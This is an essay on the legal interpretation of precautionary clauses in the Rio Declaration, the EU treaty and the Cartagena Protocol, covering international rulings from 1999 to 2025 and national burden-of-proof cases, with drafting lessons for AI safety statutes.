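# How courts and agencies reinterpret precautionary clauses, and what follows for AI safety statutes

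## Three precautionary clauses and how to tell when their meaning has shifted

A precautionary clause is a legal provision on how to act when a harm is possible but not scientifically established. The usual argument for such clauses is that regulators have acted too late in the past. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved a causal link, for example between asbestos and lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived, much of the damage could no longer be prevented. In *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament, Bourguignon (2015) found some form of precaution in almost every international environmental treaty since the early 1990s.

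Precautionary clauses differ a good deal in wording, although people commonly speak of "the precautionary principle" in the singular. Courts and agencies have had more than thirty years to decide what the words mean. Legislators now drafting AI safety statutes must also choose words to address a grave harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, and they can learn from how those earlier clauses have been interpreted.

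Three of the best-known precautionary clauses are Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), and a group of provisions in the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. They use similar terms but differ in almost every other way.

### The operative words

Lawyers distinguish a text's operative provisions, which create rights, powers or duties, from its preamble or recitals, which give background and purpose. They also consider what kind of legal instrument contains the provision.

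Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) has two sentences. Under the first, "the precautionary approach shall be widely applied by States according to their capabilities". The second applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In those cases, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. States adopted the declaration at a United Nations conference that June. States do not ratify declarations, and a declaration is not binding by its own force.

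The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not" be used as a reason for delay. "Shall" is the verb of legal duty, and the drafters did not use it everywhere. Principle 8, for example, says that states "should" reduce unsustainable consumption. Yet the declaration is not legally binding. The UN climate convention, also of 1992, is a binding treaty with a nearly identical sentence, but *The Precautionary Principle*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, quotes it as saying only "should not". A reader who looks only at the verb or only at the document's legal status will therefore misjudge the clause.

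Article 191(2) belongs to one of the EU's founding treaties, which bind the Union's institutions and prevail over ordinary EU legislation. According to EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), Union environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" and on the principles of prevention, rectifying damage at source, and making the polluter pay. The treaty does not define the precautionary principle, but the surrounding text gives some context. Where appropriate, EU harmonisation measures must include a safeguard clause that lets member states take provisional measures for non-economic environmental reasons, subject to Union inspection. A provisional measure is one that authorities must review, or that lapses, as evidence comes in. Article 191(3) requires the Union, in preparing its policy, to take account of available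 scientific data and of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action".

The Cartagena Protocol is a treaty on the movement of living modified organisms, which are organisms with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. States adopted it on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003 (National Coordination Centre on Access to Genetic Resources and Benefit-Sharing, *Text of the Cartagena Protocol*). The quotations here are from the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000). Article 1 sets the objective "in accordance with the precautionary approach contained in Principle 15". Article 10(6) covers organisms that an importer means to release into the environment, such as seed, and Article 11(8) covers those for food, feed or processing, such as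 a cargo of grain. Under both, a lack of scientific certainty "due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge" about the extent of potential adverse effects "shall not prevent" the importing Party "from taking a decision, as appropriate" on the import to avoid or minimise those effects.

Article 10(6) is binding law that allows, but does not oblige, an importing country to refuse the seed when the science is incomplete. A decision under Article 10 must follow a risk assessment, and the importer must give reasons for any decision short of unconditional consent. Article 12 allows the importer to revisit a decision at any time in light of new information. An exporter may ask for a review on similar grounds, and the importer must answer within ninety days, but a refusal does not expire automatically.

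### Where the wording came from

Most accounts trace the precautionary principle to West Germany, where officials preparing air pollution legislation in the 1970s worked with a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which Bourguignon also translates as "foresight principle". The German concept was broader than the English terms suggest. IATP's *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* describes it as including risk prevention, a loose form of cost-effectiveness, ethical responsibility for the integrity of natural systems, and the fallibility of human understanding. IISD notes that some legal scholars instead trace the principle to Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, which they say reversed the burden of proof for environmentally hazardous activities. The origin matters because precaution is mainly a way for the state to plan in the German version, but a rule about who must prove what in the Swedish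 one.

The idea entered international texts in the 1980s. In 1987 ministers of the North Sea states accepted that precaution might require action before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they made a much stronger commitment, to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Bourguignon quotes both declarations. That year the leaders of the European Community also undertook to base environmental action on "preventive and precautionary action". The Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, printed their declaration in *Aspects of EC Environment Policy* (1990).

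The closest ancestor of the later clauses is the Bergen Declaration, which ministers from Europe and North America adopted in Norway in May 1990. Under its seventh paragraph, which the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 4* (1999) reproduces, "policies must be based on the precautionary principle" and environmental measures "must anticipate, prevent and attack" the causes of degradation. If the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, governments "should not" treat incomplete scientific certainty as a ground for delay. The two texts of 1992 resemble different parts of this paragraph. The EU treaty has the sentence about the basis of policy, with no explanation attached, and Rio has the sentence about uncertainty. The resemblance does not prove direct borrowing, but it helps explain why two clauses with the same origins differ so much.

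The European wording came first. Governments signed the Maastricht Treaty on 7 February 1992, and it took effect on 1 November 1993, according to CVCE's *The Treaty on European Union (1992)*. The treaty's sentence on precaution, now in Article 191(2), has hardly changed since, except that "Union" replaced "Community". Any large change in what it requires must therefore have come from outside the text.

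The wording of the Rio Declaration was still unsettled a month after Maastricht. On 19 March 1992, China and Pakistan tabled a draft for the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the UN. Principle 12 of that draft (United Nations, *Rio de Janeiro Charter/Declaration on Environment and Development*, 1992) kept the Bergen verbs: precautionary measures by all states "must anticipate, prevent, attack or minimize the causes" of environmental damage. The sentence on uncertainty contained the words "should not be used", and under the last sentence, measures were to take account of different socio-economic contexts.

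The text that states adopted in June is weaker than the March draft in some respects and firmer in others. In place of a duty to anticipate and prevent, it has the "wide" application of an approach, which is vaguer and weaker. It also has "shall not" in place of "should not", which is firmer. The principle no longer includes the sentence on socio-economic contexts, though Principle 11 of the final declaration makes a similar point about environmental standards. "Cost-effective" and the reference to capabilities were already in the March draft, so the developing countries' own proposal contained two of the limits that later readers would find in Principle 15. Japan, Canada, Australia, the European Community's members and a group of Nordic states had all submitted rival proposals, according to a United Nations list of documents, so these differences should not be read as edits to a single manuscript.

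Cartagena's drafting history is better documented. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a record of the negotiations by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, follows the text from meeting to meeting. The European Community proposed that Article 1 refer to the precautionary "principle". After opposition, the negotiators compromised on "approach", tied to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. According to IISD, some governments prefer "approach" because they think it carries less legal weight. It is doubtful how much difference the word makes, because the Swedish version of the Declaration uses *försiktighetsprincipen*, the precautionary principle, where the English has "approach".

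Article 10(6) was harder to settle. An earlier draft provided that lack of *full* scientific certainty, or of scientific consensus, would not prevent an importing party from *prohibiting* an import. In January 2000 the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States) asked for the provision to be deleted, arguing that it was superfluous and departed from the wording of Principle 15. Most developing countries and the Central and Eastern European states could accept the draft, while the EU and a smaller group of mediating countries wanted different wording. Negotiators settled the final text after consultations on 28 January, a day before adoption. They removed "full" and "scientific consensus", and replaced the power to prohibit an import with a power to take "a decision, as appropriate".

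### Four elements, side by side

The three clauses can be compared using four elements that the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin found in most precautionary principles in 1999, which are threat, uncertainty, action and command. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) puts them in one conditional sentence: if there is a threat, and it is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The threat is the feared harm, uncertainty is the state of knowledge about it, action is the response, and command is how binding that response is, from permitted to obligatory. Threat and uncertainty together form the trigger, which is the harm and the evidence that must be present before the clause applies. A qualifier is a word or phrase that limits any of these, such as "serious or irreversible".

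| | Rio Principle 15 | Article 191(2) TFEU | Cartagena Articles 10(6) and 11(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Serious or irreversible damage" | Not specified | "Potential adverse effects" on biological diversity, with risks to human health also in view |
| Uncertainty | "Lack of full scientific certainty" | Not specified | Lack of certainty, from insufficient information, about the extent of the effects |
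| Action | Measures to prevent environmental degradation | Environmental policy in general | A decision on an import |
| Command | The approach "shall be widely applied"; uncertainty "shall not" be a reason for delay | Policy "shall be based on" the principle | Uncertainty "shall not prevent" a decision |
| Qualifiers | "According to their capabilities"; "serious or irreversible"; "cost-effective" | None attached to the principle; data, benefits and costs in Article 191(3) | "As appropriate"; risk assessment for decisions under Article 10 |
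| Definition | None as such; the second sentence often serves as one | None | None; Article 1 refers to Principle 15 |
| Addressee | States | The Union, in its environmental policy | The importing party |

The last row simplifies EU practice. EU institutions apply the principle when they legislate and when they check national compliance, but member states also invoke it to justify exceptions from EU rules, as *The Application of the Precautionary Principle* points out, so the same words can support either more EU regulation or resistance to it.

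Sandin and colleagues doubt that the Rio sentence guides action as the other clauses do. They call it "argumentative" because it bars the argument that uncertainty justifies waiting but doesn't say what anyone should do. In their view, it amounts to little more than a ban on arguments from ignorance, which logicians already regard as fallacious. This is a fair account of the second sentence, but it overlooks the first, which tells states to apply something without defining it. What the clause requires depends largely on which of the two sentences a court treats as the rule.

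Article 10(6) of the Cartagena Protocol leaves room for more precaution than the Rio sentence because it omits two qualifiers. Without "serious or irreversible", an importing country need only point to potential adverse effects. Without "cost-effective", nobody can object under Article 10(6) itself that a refusal costs too much for what it achieves.

The effect of dropping "full" is less clear. Read literally, the change matters little, because anyone who lacks full certainty also lacks certainty. But "full" suggests that a small residual doubt is enough, so an opponent of an import ban could argue that without it the clause requires a more substantial gap in knowledge. The added words support that argument because they require the uncertainty to come from insufficient information. That requirement fits badly where data are plentiful but experts disagree about them, a situation the deleted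 phrase on scientific consensus would have covered. Cartagena is therefore broader than Rio on harm and cost, and arguably narrower on uncertainty.

### What counts as drift

A clause drifts when courts or agencies change what it requires or permits by interpreting or applying it, while its text stays the same. They amplify the clause if it comes to require or permit more precaution, and narrow it if it comes to require or permit less. Drift need not be a mistake, since a court that gives content to an empty phrase may be doing what the drafters expected.

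Ordinary application to new facts is one of three things that resemble drift. Suppose an importing country refuses a modified maize under Article 10(6), and ten years later refuses a modified salmon on the same kind of evidence and by the same reasoning. The scope of the permission has not changed. If the country had refused the salmon without a risk assessment, and a tribunal had approved, the meaning of the provisions would have changed.

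Amendment is different again because it changes the words. Between 1987 and 1990, the North Sea ministers went from committing to act on unclear evidence of a causal link to committing to act even with no evidence of one. This made the commitment much stronger, but they did it by writing a new declaration. The changes between the drafts and the final text of Cartagena were also changes in wording.

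Failing to enforce a clause does not change its text or meaning. If a country lets in every cargo, that does not show that it lacks the power to stop one under Article 11(8). Non-enforcement is harder to distinguish from reinterpretation when officials explain their inaction by their reading of the clause, because that reading can change what the clause means if other authorities come to share it.

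A claim of drift therefore needs a baseline reading, a later reading, a direction, and the words that allowed the change. The baseline is the hardest to establish. For Cartagena, the text and negotiating record provide a fairly firm one. For Principle 15, the baseline could be the modest reading of Sandin and colleagues or a fuller one that gives weight to the first sentence. The wording of Article 191(2) provides almost no baseline, so we have to use the earliest authoritative readings, including the European Commission's Communication of 2000. Some apparent drift in EU law may be the first interpretation of an undefined term rather than a change in its meaning.

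The later reading must come from a body with authority to apply the clause, but it need not concern the clause's content. For example, an international tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber mainly changed Principle 15's legal force when it connected the principle in 2011 with states' duty of due diligence (the duty to take the measures reasonably expected of a state, whatever the result).

Bourguignon offers a rough scale for judging which direction a clause's meaning has shifted. Under the minimal interpretation, uncertainty does not justify inaction; under the median, it justifies action; and under the maximal, it makes regulation necessary until someone has shown that there is no hazard. The Rio sentence on uncertainty is at the minimal end, and Cartagena's permission is near the middle. The scale ignores how severe the harm is, as Bourguignon concedes, so two readings can have the same position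 on it and still differ in practice.

The fourth item, the words, matters most to a drafter. If a court or agency based its reading on a particular phrase, a different phrase might have prevented it. Otherwise, the reading came from something else, perhaps another law or the court's habits, and better drafting of the clause alone may not help.

### Interpretation, review and proof

Treaty interpretation follows rules that states codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble. The interpreter must also take into account later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes their agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that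 apply between them. Under Article 32, an interpreter may use the drafting history and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty only as a supplement, either to confirm a meaning or to settle it where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

Article 10(6) of the Cartagena Protocol illustrates these rules because it omits two of Principle 15's qualifiers, "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective". An exporting country could argue that the qualifiers still apply, because Article 1 and the preamble both refer to the approach in Principle 15 and form part of the context and purpose of Article 10(6). An importing country would start from the ordinary meaning of a paragraph that lacks those words. It could add, under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, that the negotiators adopted the text without the qualifiers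 even though the Miami Group complained about the departure from Principle 15. The importer's argument is stronger, since the omission is plain and the parties knew of it. The exporter's argument is still respectable, but it is available only because the drafters cross-referred to Rio. The preamble's language on existing international agreements could support further arguments.

The Vienna rules apply less directly to the other two clauses. The Rio Declaration is not a treaty, although lawyers often interpret it in a similar way. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the Union's treaties mainly by its own method, which considers wording, context and aims and tends to give the aims much weight. Under either approach, later practice or a broad purpose can legitimately change what a clause means, so a shift in meaning is a normal result of interpretation, though occasionally an abuse of it.

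Outcomes also depend on the standard of review, which is how closely a court checks a decision by a legislature or an agency. If an agency bans a pesticide based on a few disputed studies, one court might ask only whether the agency made a manifest error, and uphold the ban. Another might weigh the studies afresh and annul it. Both courts may understand the precautionary clause in the same way. A run of judgments in favour of bans is therefore weak evidence that a clause's meaning has broadened, unless the judges also explain the clause differently than before.

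The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If studies of a pesticide don't settle whether it is harmful, it stays on the market when the agency bears the burden, and a ban stands when the manufacturer does. IISD describes reversing the burden, so that the proponent of an activity must prove it harmless, as part of the precautionary principle, but Bourguignon reports that most experts think the principle does not call for this. The wording of the three clauses favours the experts' view, since none of them assigns the burden. The Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, expressly places it on the proponent.

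The Cartagena Protocol comes nearest to reversing the burden of proof, and it does so through procedure. Under Article 15, the importing party may require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and may require the party that notified it of the shipment to pay. Under Article 10(5), the importing party's silence does not count as consent. These rules shift the work, the expense and the consequences of delay away from the importing party. But if the exporter carries out the assessment and the results are inconclusive, Article 10(6) leaves the importing party free to decide either way. A court that read a full reversal of the burden into Principle 15 would be amplifying the clause, and would need support from outside the sentence on scientific certainty.

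## Binding force: how Rio Principle 15 became part of a legal duty

International courts now use Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration to work out what states must do under binding duties, although the Declaration itself is not binding. They reached this position in five rulings between 1999 and 2025. Two came in disputes between states, and three were advisory opinions, in which a court answers a legal question from an international body. Advisory opinions are not themselves binding, but later courts often follow them.

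### Two disputes: tuna and pulp mills

In 1999 Australia and New Zealand began arbitration against Japan over southern bluefin tuna. The three countries had agreed national catch limits, and Japan had started an experimental fishing programme that the other two said took it over its share. Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, for temporary orders to apply until the arbitrators could sit. They asked, among other things, that all three countries "act consistently with the precautionary principle".

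The parties agreed that the southern bluefin tuna stock was at its lowest level in history, but disagreed about whether it was recovering and whether Japan's experimental fishing programme endangered it. Japan argued that this disagreement was scientific, not legal. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), ITLOS accepted that it could not "conclusively assess" the evidence, but held that the countries should act "with prudence and caution". It told them to keep to their last agreed catch limits, which for Japan meant 6,065 tonnes a year. Any experimental catch would count towards a country's limit unless the other parties agreed otherwise. The tribunal did not grant the request about the precautionary principle, and its order did not mention Principle 15.

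The order was precautionary in effect, since the judges restricted the catch despite scientific uncertainty, but it is less clear that they were applying a precautionary rule. The Law of the Sea Convention allows the Tribunal to order temporary measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and courts that grant temporary relief usually have to act before the facts are settled. Judge Treves wrote in a separate opinion that a precautionary approach was "hinted at" in the order (*Southern Bluefin Tuna*, 1999). Schiffman, in *The Precautionary Approach at the International Tribunal*, credits the separate opinions of Treves, Laing and Shearer with helping to define the approach. A later book chapter, *Precautionary principle/approach and the United Nations Convention*, treats the case as the cornerstone of precaution in the law of the sea. That is truer in hindsight than it was at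 the time, because the arbitrators decided in 2000 that they had no jurisdiction and revoked the measures.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, was also guarded in 2010, when it decided Argentina's case against Uruguay over pulp mills on the River Uruguay. It accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" in interpreting and applying the two countries' treaty on the river, but denied that precaution therefore reverses the burden of proof. A state reading these two rulings in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that judges could take precaution into account, but that Principle 15 itself required nothing.

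### The Seabed Disputes Chamber's opinion of 2011

The change came in a case about seabed mining. Companies may mine beyond national waters only if a state sponsors them. Nauru, a small Pacific state, had sponsored a company that wanted to explore for polymetallic nodules, mineral deposits on the ocean floor. Nauru worried that if the company caused damage, it could face liabilities far beyond its means. It raised the matter with the International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining. The Authority's Council then asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what legal obligations sponsoring states have. The Chamber replied in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

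The Chamber gave Principle 15 legal effect in two ways. The simpler one is incorporation by reference, in which a binding text takes in the words of another text by citing it. Under the Authority's regulations on nodules and on polymetallic sulphides, another type of deposit, sponsoring states "shall apply a precautionary approach, as reflected in Principle 15". The Chamber held in paragraph 127 that these provisions "transform this non-binding statement" into a binding obligation.

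The Chamber gave the Authority's new rule its plain meaning, so this part of the opinion is not drift. The rule also kept the qualifiers in Principle 15. In paragraphs 128 and 129, the Chamber noted that Principle 15 limits the approach to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and to "cost-effective" measures, and that "according to their capabilities" allows for differences between states. It later concluded that the obligation may be stricter for developed states than for developing ones, depending on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field.

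The sulphides regulations also contain a duty to follow "best environmental practices", in the same paragraph as the duty of precaution. The Chamber held that the reference to capabilities does not apply to best environmental practices. Nauru could therefore plead its limited means against the duty of precaution but not against the other duty, and the only reason was that the duty of precaution cited Principle 15. This is one of the clearest cases in the international rulings of wording deciding a result. A legislator who tells AI developers to follow a voluntary safety code "as reflected in" some published document should expect the document's limiting phrases to become law along with its demands.

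The Chamber also gave precaution legal effect through the Law of the Sea Convention itself, under which sponsoring states have a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors obey the rules. The Chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence, which demands more of a state when the activity is riskier. In paragraph 131, it described the precautionary approach as "an integral part" of that duty, which applies "even outside the scope of the Regulations".

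According to paragraph 131, the duty to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage applies where the scientific evidence is insufficient "but where there are plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregarded those risks would breach the duty. The paragraph does not repeat the phrases "serious or irreversible", "cost-effective" or "according to their capabilities" from Principle 15.

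The Chamber then applied this reasoning to mining contracts. The standard contract for sulphides required the contractor to take a precautionary approach, while the older standard contract for nodules did not mention one. The Chamber held that, because of the general duty, states must still make nodule contractors adopt the approach.

The Chamber cited the 1999 tuna order as authority for the link between due diligence and precaution, which it found "implicit" there. The order is weak support, because the precautionary principle appears in it only where the judges recite what the applicants claimed and requested. In their own reasoning, the judges used neither that term nor "due diligence". The better justification is practical, since a duty to take all appropriate measures against damage from mining would achieve little if it began only once somebody had proved that the damage would occur.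 That argument does not rely on the text of Principle 15, which suggests that the Chamber could have reached its conclusion in paragraph 131 without the Rio Declaration.

### The two climate opinions

ITLOS (2024) extended the 2011 reasoning to climate change, at the request of a commission of small island states. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention predates Rio by ten years and does not mention precaution, but it requires states to take all measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution. The Tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions are a form of this pollution and that states "must apply the precautionary approach" in regulating them. It reasoned that the approach was implicit in the Convention because the Convention's definition of pollution includes potential as well as actual harm.

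The Tribunal also changed the formula slightly. In 2011, a state breached its duty if it "disregarded" plausible risks. In 2024, a state would breach it by disregarding the risks or if it "did not adequately account for" them, even where the evidence on their probability and severity was insufficient. A government that commissioned a study and then did very little would now find it harder to defend itself. The Tribunal did not have to decide how far the duty extends to speculative risks, because scientists had already established that the harm in this case was serious.

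The UN General Assembly had put wider questions about climate change to the ICJ, which answered in July 2025. United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) quotes Principle 15 in full among the principles that guide interpretation. The Court returned to it in paragraph 293, when explaining the due diligence that states must show to prevent significant harm to the environment, but restated only the sentence on uncertainty. In paragraph 294 it agreed with the Seabed Disputes Chamber that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

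The Court concluded from this only that the precautionary approach or principle, "where applicable, guides States" in determining what their duty of prevention requires. It added elsewhere that precaution and the other guiding principles are not "standalone obligations" under the climate treaties. The ICJ therefore endorsed the Chamber's formula, under which a state can be in breach, but "guides" is weaker than the "must apply" of 2024.

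These statements are compatible. A state can lose a case for failing to prevent harm, and evidence that it ignored a plausible risk would count against it, but it cannot lose merely for breaching the precautionary principle, because the Court did not recognise a separate duty to follow it. In practice, the word "guides" leaves a court free to decide how much weight precaution deserves in a given case.

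The 2025 opinion also shows that incorporating a principle by reference does not always create an obligation, because the principle's legal force depends on the wording of the reference. The Court found that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both incorporate precaution by referring to the principles of the UN climate convention. But those references are in preambles and describe the parties as "being guided" by the principles, whereas the mining regulations said "shall apply", which made precaution a duty.

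### Have the qualifiers been lost?

On one view, the courts have quietly removed the limits that states negotiated at Rio. The argument has four premises:

1. Principle 15 demands action on an uncertain threat only where the damage would be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective, and only according to each state's capabilities.
2. Paragraph 131 of the 2011 opinion describes a precautionary duty with a lower trigger and without these limits.
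3. That duty applies even where no binding text cites Principle 15, so the limits cannot come in by reference.
4. The later courts adopted the reasoning of paragraph 131.

If all four are true, states owe more precaution than they accepted in 1992, and the courts have amplified the clause.

The premise about paragraph 131 is the easiest to challenge. The Chamber had listed the qualifiers only a few sentences earlier and kept using the same term, "the precautionary approach", so it may have meant the qualifiers to apply there too. The ICJ's opinion somewhat supports this reading. Paragraph 293 repeats "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective" immediately before the Court adopts the Chamber's formula, and the Court evidently saw no conflict between the two. But the formula itself refers only to "potential risks", and a lawyer relying on it can quote it without the preceding sentence.

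A more important reply is that due diligence brings the qualifiers back, because it requires only what a state can reasonably do. The table compares the versions of the duty.

| Qualifier in Principle 15 | Regulations that cite Principle 15 (2011) | Due diligence (2011) | Due diligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious or irreversible damage" | Applies | Not repeated; "plausible indications of potential risks" | Risk of "significant" harm; more demanding as harm becomes graver or likelier |
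| "Cost-effective" | Applies | Not repeated; "appropriate" measures | Cost of technology "may be a crucial factor" |
| "According to their capabilities" | Applies | Not repeated; general duties the same for all sponsoring states | "A key factor" |

The reply works best for capabilities. In paragraphs 290 to 292, the ICJ treated a state's capabilities as a key factor in what due diligence requires, and expected more of states as their economies develop. It also accepted that a state without the capacity to obtain and act on scientific information might not be in breach when it fails to take preventive measures, although limited resources "cannot justify undue delay" or a general exemption. This reading is still close to the original meaning of "according to their capabilities" in Principle 15.

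In 2011, states could not fully rely on this reply. The Chamber of ITLOS held that the general duties of sponsoring states apply equally to developed and developing countries, because it feared that mining companies would otherwise set up in poor states to enjoy lighter regulation. A state's capabilities mattered only for the duty that came from citing Principle 15. In 2024, ITLOS held that what two paragraphs of the Law of the Sea Convention's article on pollution require may vary with a state's means, although only the first paragraph refers to capabilities. The two rulings removed the qualifier from the general duty and then restored it, without any amendment to a text.

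Cost returned in a different form in paragraph 286, where the ICJ asked whether the cost of a technology affects what can reasonably be expected of a particular state, given its capabilities. The Rio sentence refers instead to cost-effectiveness, which depends on whether a measure achieves enough for what it costs, whoever pays. Suppose a rich country can easily afford a filter that removes very little pollution. Under the Rio sentence, it could object that the filter is poor value. That objection is weaker under paragraph 286, although the country could still argue that the filter is not an "appropriate" measure.

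The ICJ's duty of prevention has a lower harm threshold than Principle 15. It arises where there is a risk of "significant" harm, and the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, explained in 2001 that significant harm need not be serious. The Court partly offset the lower threshold by requiring less of states when the harm is less grave or less likely. Under the 2025 duty, a state that faces a plausible risk of moderate, reversible damage must therefore take some precaution, but the Rio sentence on uncertainty did not cover that case.

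The argument that the qualifiers have been lost is thus about half right. Courts have made precaution stricter on the severity of harm, probably also on cost, but very little on capabilities. They have also changed how the limits operate. "Serious or irreversible" was a condition that a government could check before deciding whether the clause applied. Courts now weigh severity, cost and capability as factors afterwards, which makes the duty harder to predict even where it is no stricter.

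### Is precaution customary law?

Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires them to. If precaution were a customary rule, it would bind nearly every state, including those that had not ratified a treaty on the subject. Whether it is one was already under discussion in 1999. *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (2021), a published law report of the tuna case, lists the question among the issues, but the order does not resolve it.

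The Chamber came closer in 2011, when it observed that a growing number of treaties had adopted precaution, many of them in the words of Principle 15, and that this had "initiated a trend" towards customary status. It did not say that precaution was already customary law. In support, it quoted the ICJ's remark in the pulp mills case that precaution "may be relevant", but left out the other half of the sentence, on the burden of proof. In 2024 the full Tribunal repeated the Chamber's sentence about a trend without saying that anything had changed since 2011.

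In 2025 the ICJ had a good opportunity to settle whether precaution is customary international law, because many of the participating states and organisations had addressed it. The court identified the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to co-operate in protecting the environment as the most directly relevant customary duties, and placed precaution in a separate group of guiding principles. World Trade Organization tribunals have likewise declined to rule on precaution's customary status.

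Whether precaution is an independent rule of customary law matters less than it used to. States already have a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, due diligence is the standard for meeting it, and the ICJ accepts that precaution is part of due diligence. Even a state outside the climate treaties must therefore pay attention to plausible risks. Recognizing precaution as an independent rule would matter mainly where the duty of prevention does not apply, for instance where a state damages only its own environment. Because the duty concerns environmental harm specifically, these rulings would not by themselves oblige a government to take precautions against a dangerous AI system.

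### "Approach" or "principle"

The belief that "principle" is a stronger word than "approach" divided the Cartagena negotiators, and it has had some judicial support. In the tuna case, Judge Laing preferred "approach" because he thought it left more flexibility. The Tribunal's majority avoided both terms.

The later rulings give little support to the belief that an "approach" is less binding than a "principle". The mining regulations used the word "approach", and the Chamber still found a binding obligation. It also noted that the French text of the standard mining contract says "principle" where the English says "approach", and it drew no distinction between them. The ICJ wrote "approach or principle" throughout its 2025 opinion.

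The ICJ held that the rule that polluters should pay for the damage they cause, Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration, was not part of the law applicable to its questions. The climate treaties do not mention the rule, and nobody has accepted that it applies directly between states without a treaty. Yet in the same opinion, the precautionary "approach or principle" helped to define a binding duty. The outcome depended on whether a binding text or an existing duty gave the court a reason to apply the rule, not on whether it was called a principle.

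### "Shall" and "will"

The word "shall" does not always create a duty, although drafters also tend to assume that it does and that softer verbs do not. The "shall" in Principle 15, for example, is not binding. The verb matters more in a treaty. In 2025, the ICJ relied on "shall" several times when it found that provisions of the climate treaties create legal duties.

Under the Paris Agreement, each party "shall" submit successive climate plans, known as nationally determined contributions. The provision on the plans' content uses "will" instead of "shall". Each new plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Some participants argued that this wording merely encourages states, and that each may decide for itself what to put in its plan.

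The Court rejected that argument in paragraph 240, where it held that "will" is used "in a prescriptive sense". In the following paragraphs, it reasoned that the plans exist to achieve the agreement's temperature goal, and that requiring states to explain and account for their plans would be pointless if they could write whatever they liked. It also found that the customary duty to prevent harm applies when states prepare the plans. The Court concluded that states have only limited discretion, and that the plans taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

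"Will" does not always have this effect. Another article provides that the agreement "will be implemented to reflect" equity and states' differing responsibilities, and there the Court found that the verb "generates an expectation". The surrounding provisions seem to have determined the word's force. "Shall" is still useful, because where the treaties used it the Court could usually find a duty in a sentence or two, whereas "will" took several paragraphs of reasoning that another court might not have followed. But a drafter who uses "will" to leave developers or regulators a free choice may find that a court reads it as a duty, and would do better to write "may" or to state that the provision creates no obligation.

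## Burden of proof: what national courts added to the Rio sentence

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration contains no rule on who must prove that an activity is harmful or safe. In 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds, and the advisory opinions of 2011 and 2025 did not reverse it either. Judges in India and Australia went further, relying on almost the same sentence about scientific certainty to shift a burden onto developers, though to very different degrees. Canada's Supreme Court did not shift any burden, and the Supreme Court of the Philippines wrote its own rule.

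### What it means to shift the burden

"Burden of proof" can mean two things. Suppose residents sue to stop a chemical plant beside a reservoir. If they bear the evidential burden, they must produce enough evidence, such as a credible study of possible leaks, for the court to take the issue seriously. If they bear the burden of persuasion, they lose if the judge still cannot tell whether the plant would leak after hearing all the evidence.

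A court can also apply a presumption of harm, treating the leak as a fact unless the company disproves it. The effect depends on what would rebut the presumption and on what the court does with the presumed fact. It might refuse the plant outright or weigh the leak against the plant's benefits.

A company that bears only an evidential burden can meet it with one competent safety study, after which the residents must still convince the judge. If the company bears the burden of persuasion, it must convince the judge with that study. Legislators can specify which burden applies, as EU legislators did for companies seeking approval of a pesticide, but the courts in India and Australia had no such wording to rely on.

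### India: the developer must show safety

In *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996), a citizens' group sued over tanneries in Tamil Nadu that discharged untreated effluent onto farmland and into rivers. India's Supreme Court defined the precautionary principle in three parts. The first two, from the Bergen Declaration of 1990, are that measures must "anticipate, prevent and attack" the causes of degradation and that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone them. The court added the third, which puts the "onus of proof" on the developer or industrialist to show that the activity is "environmentally benign".

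No Indian statute that the court relied on contained these words. The judges found the principle implied in the constitution's articles on public health and the environment and in the pollution statutes. They added that it was part of customary international law in any case, though the International Court of Justice still had not confirmed this in 2025. The court expanded the principle considerably in *Vellore*, but it did not need the reversed burden to decide the case, because surveys had already documented the tanneries' pollution.

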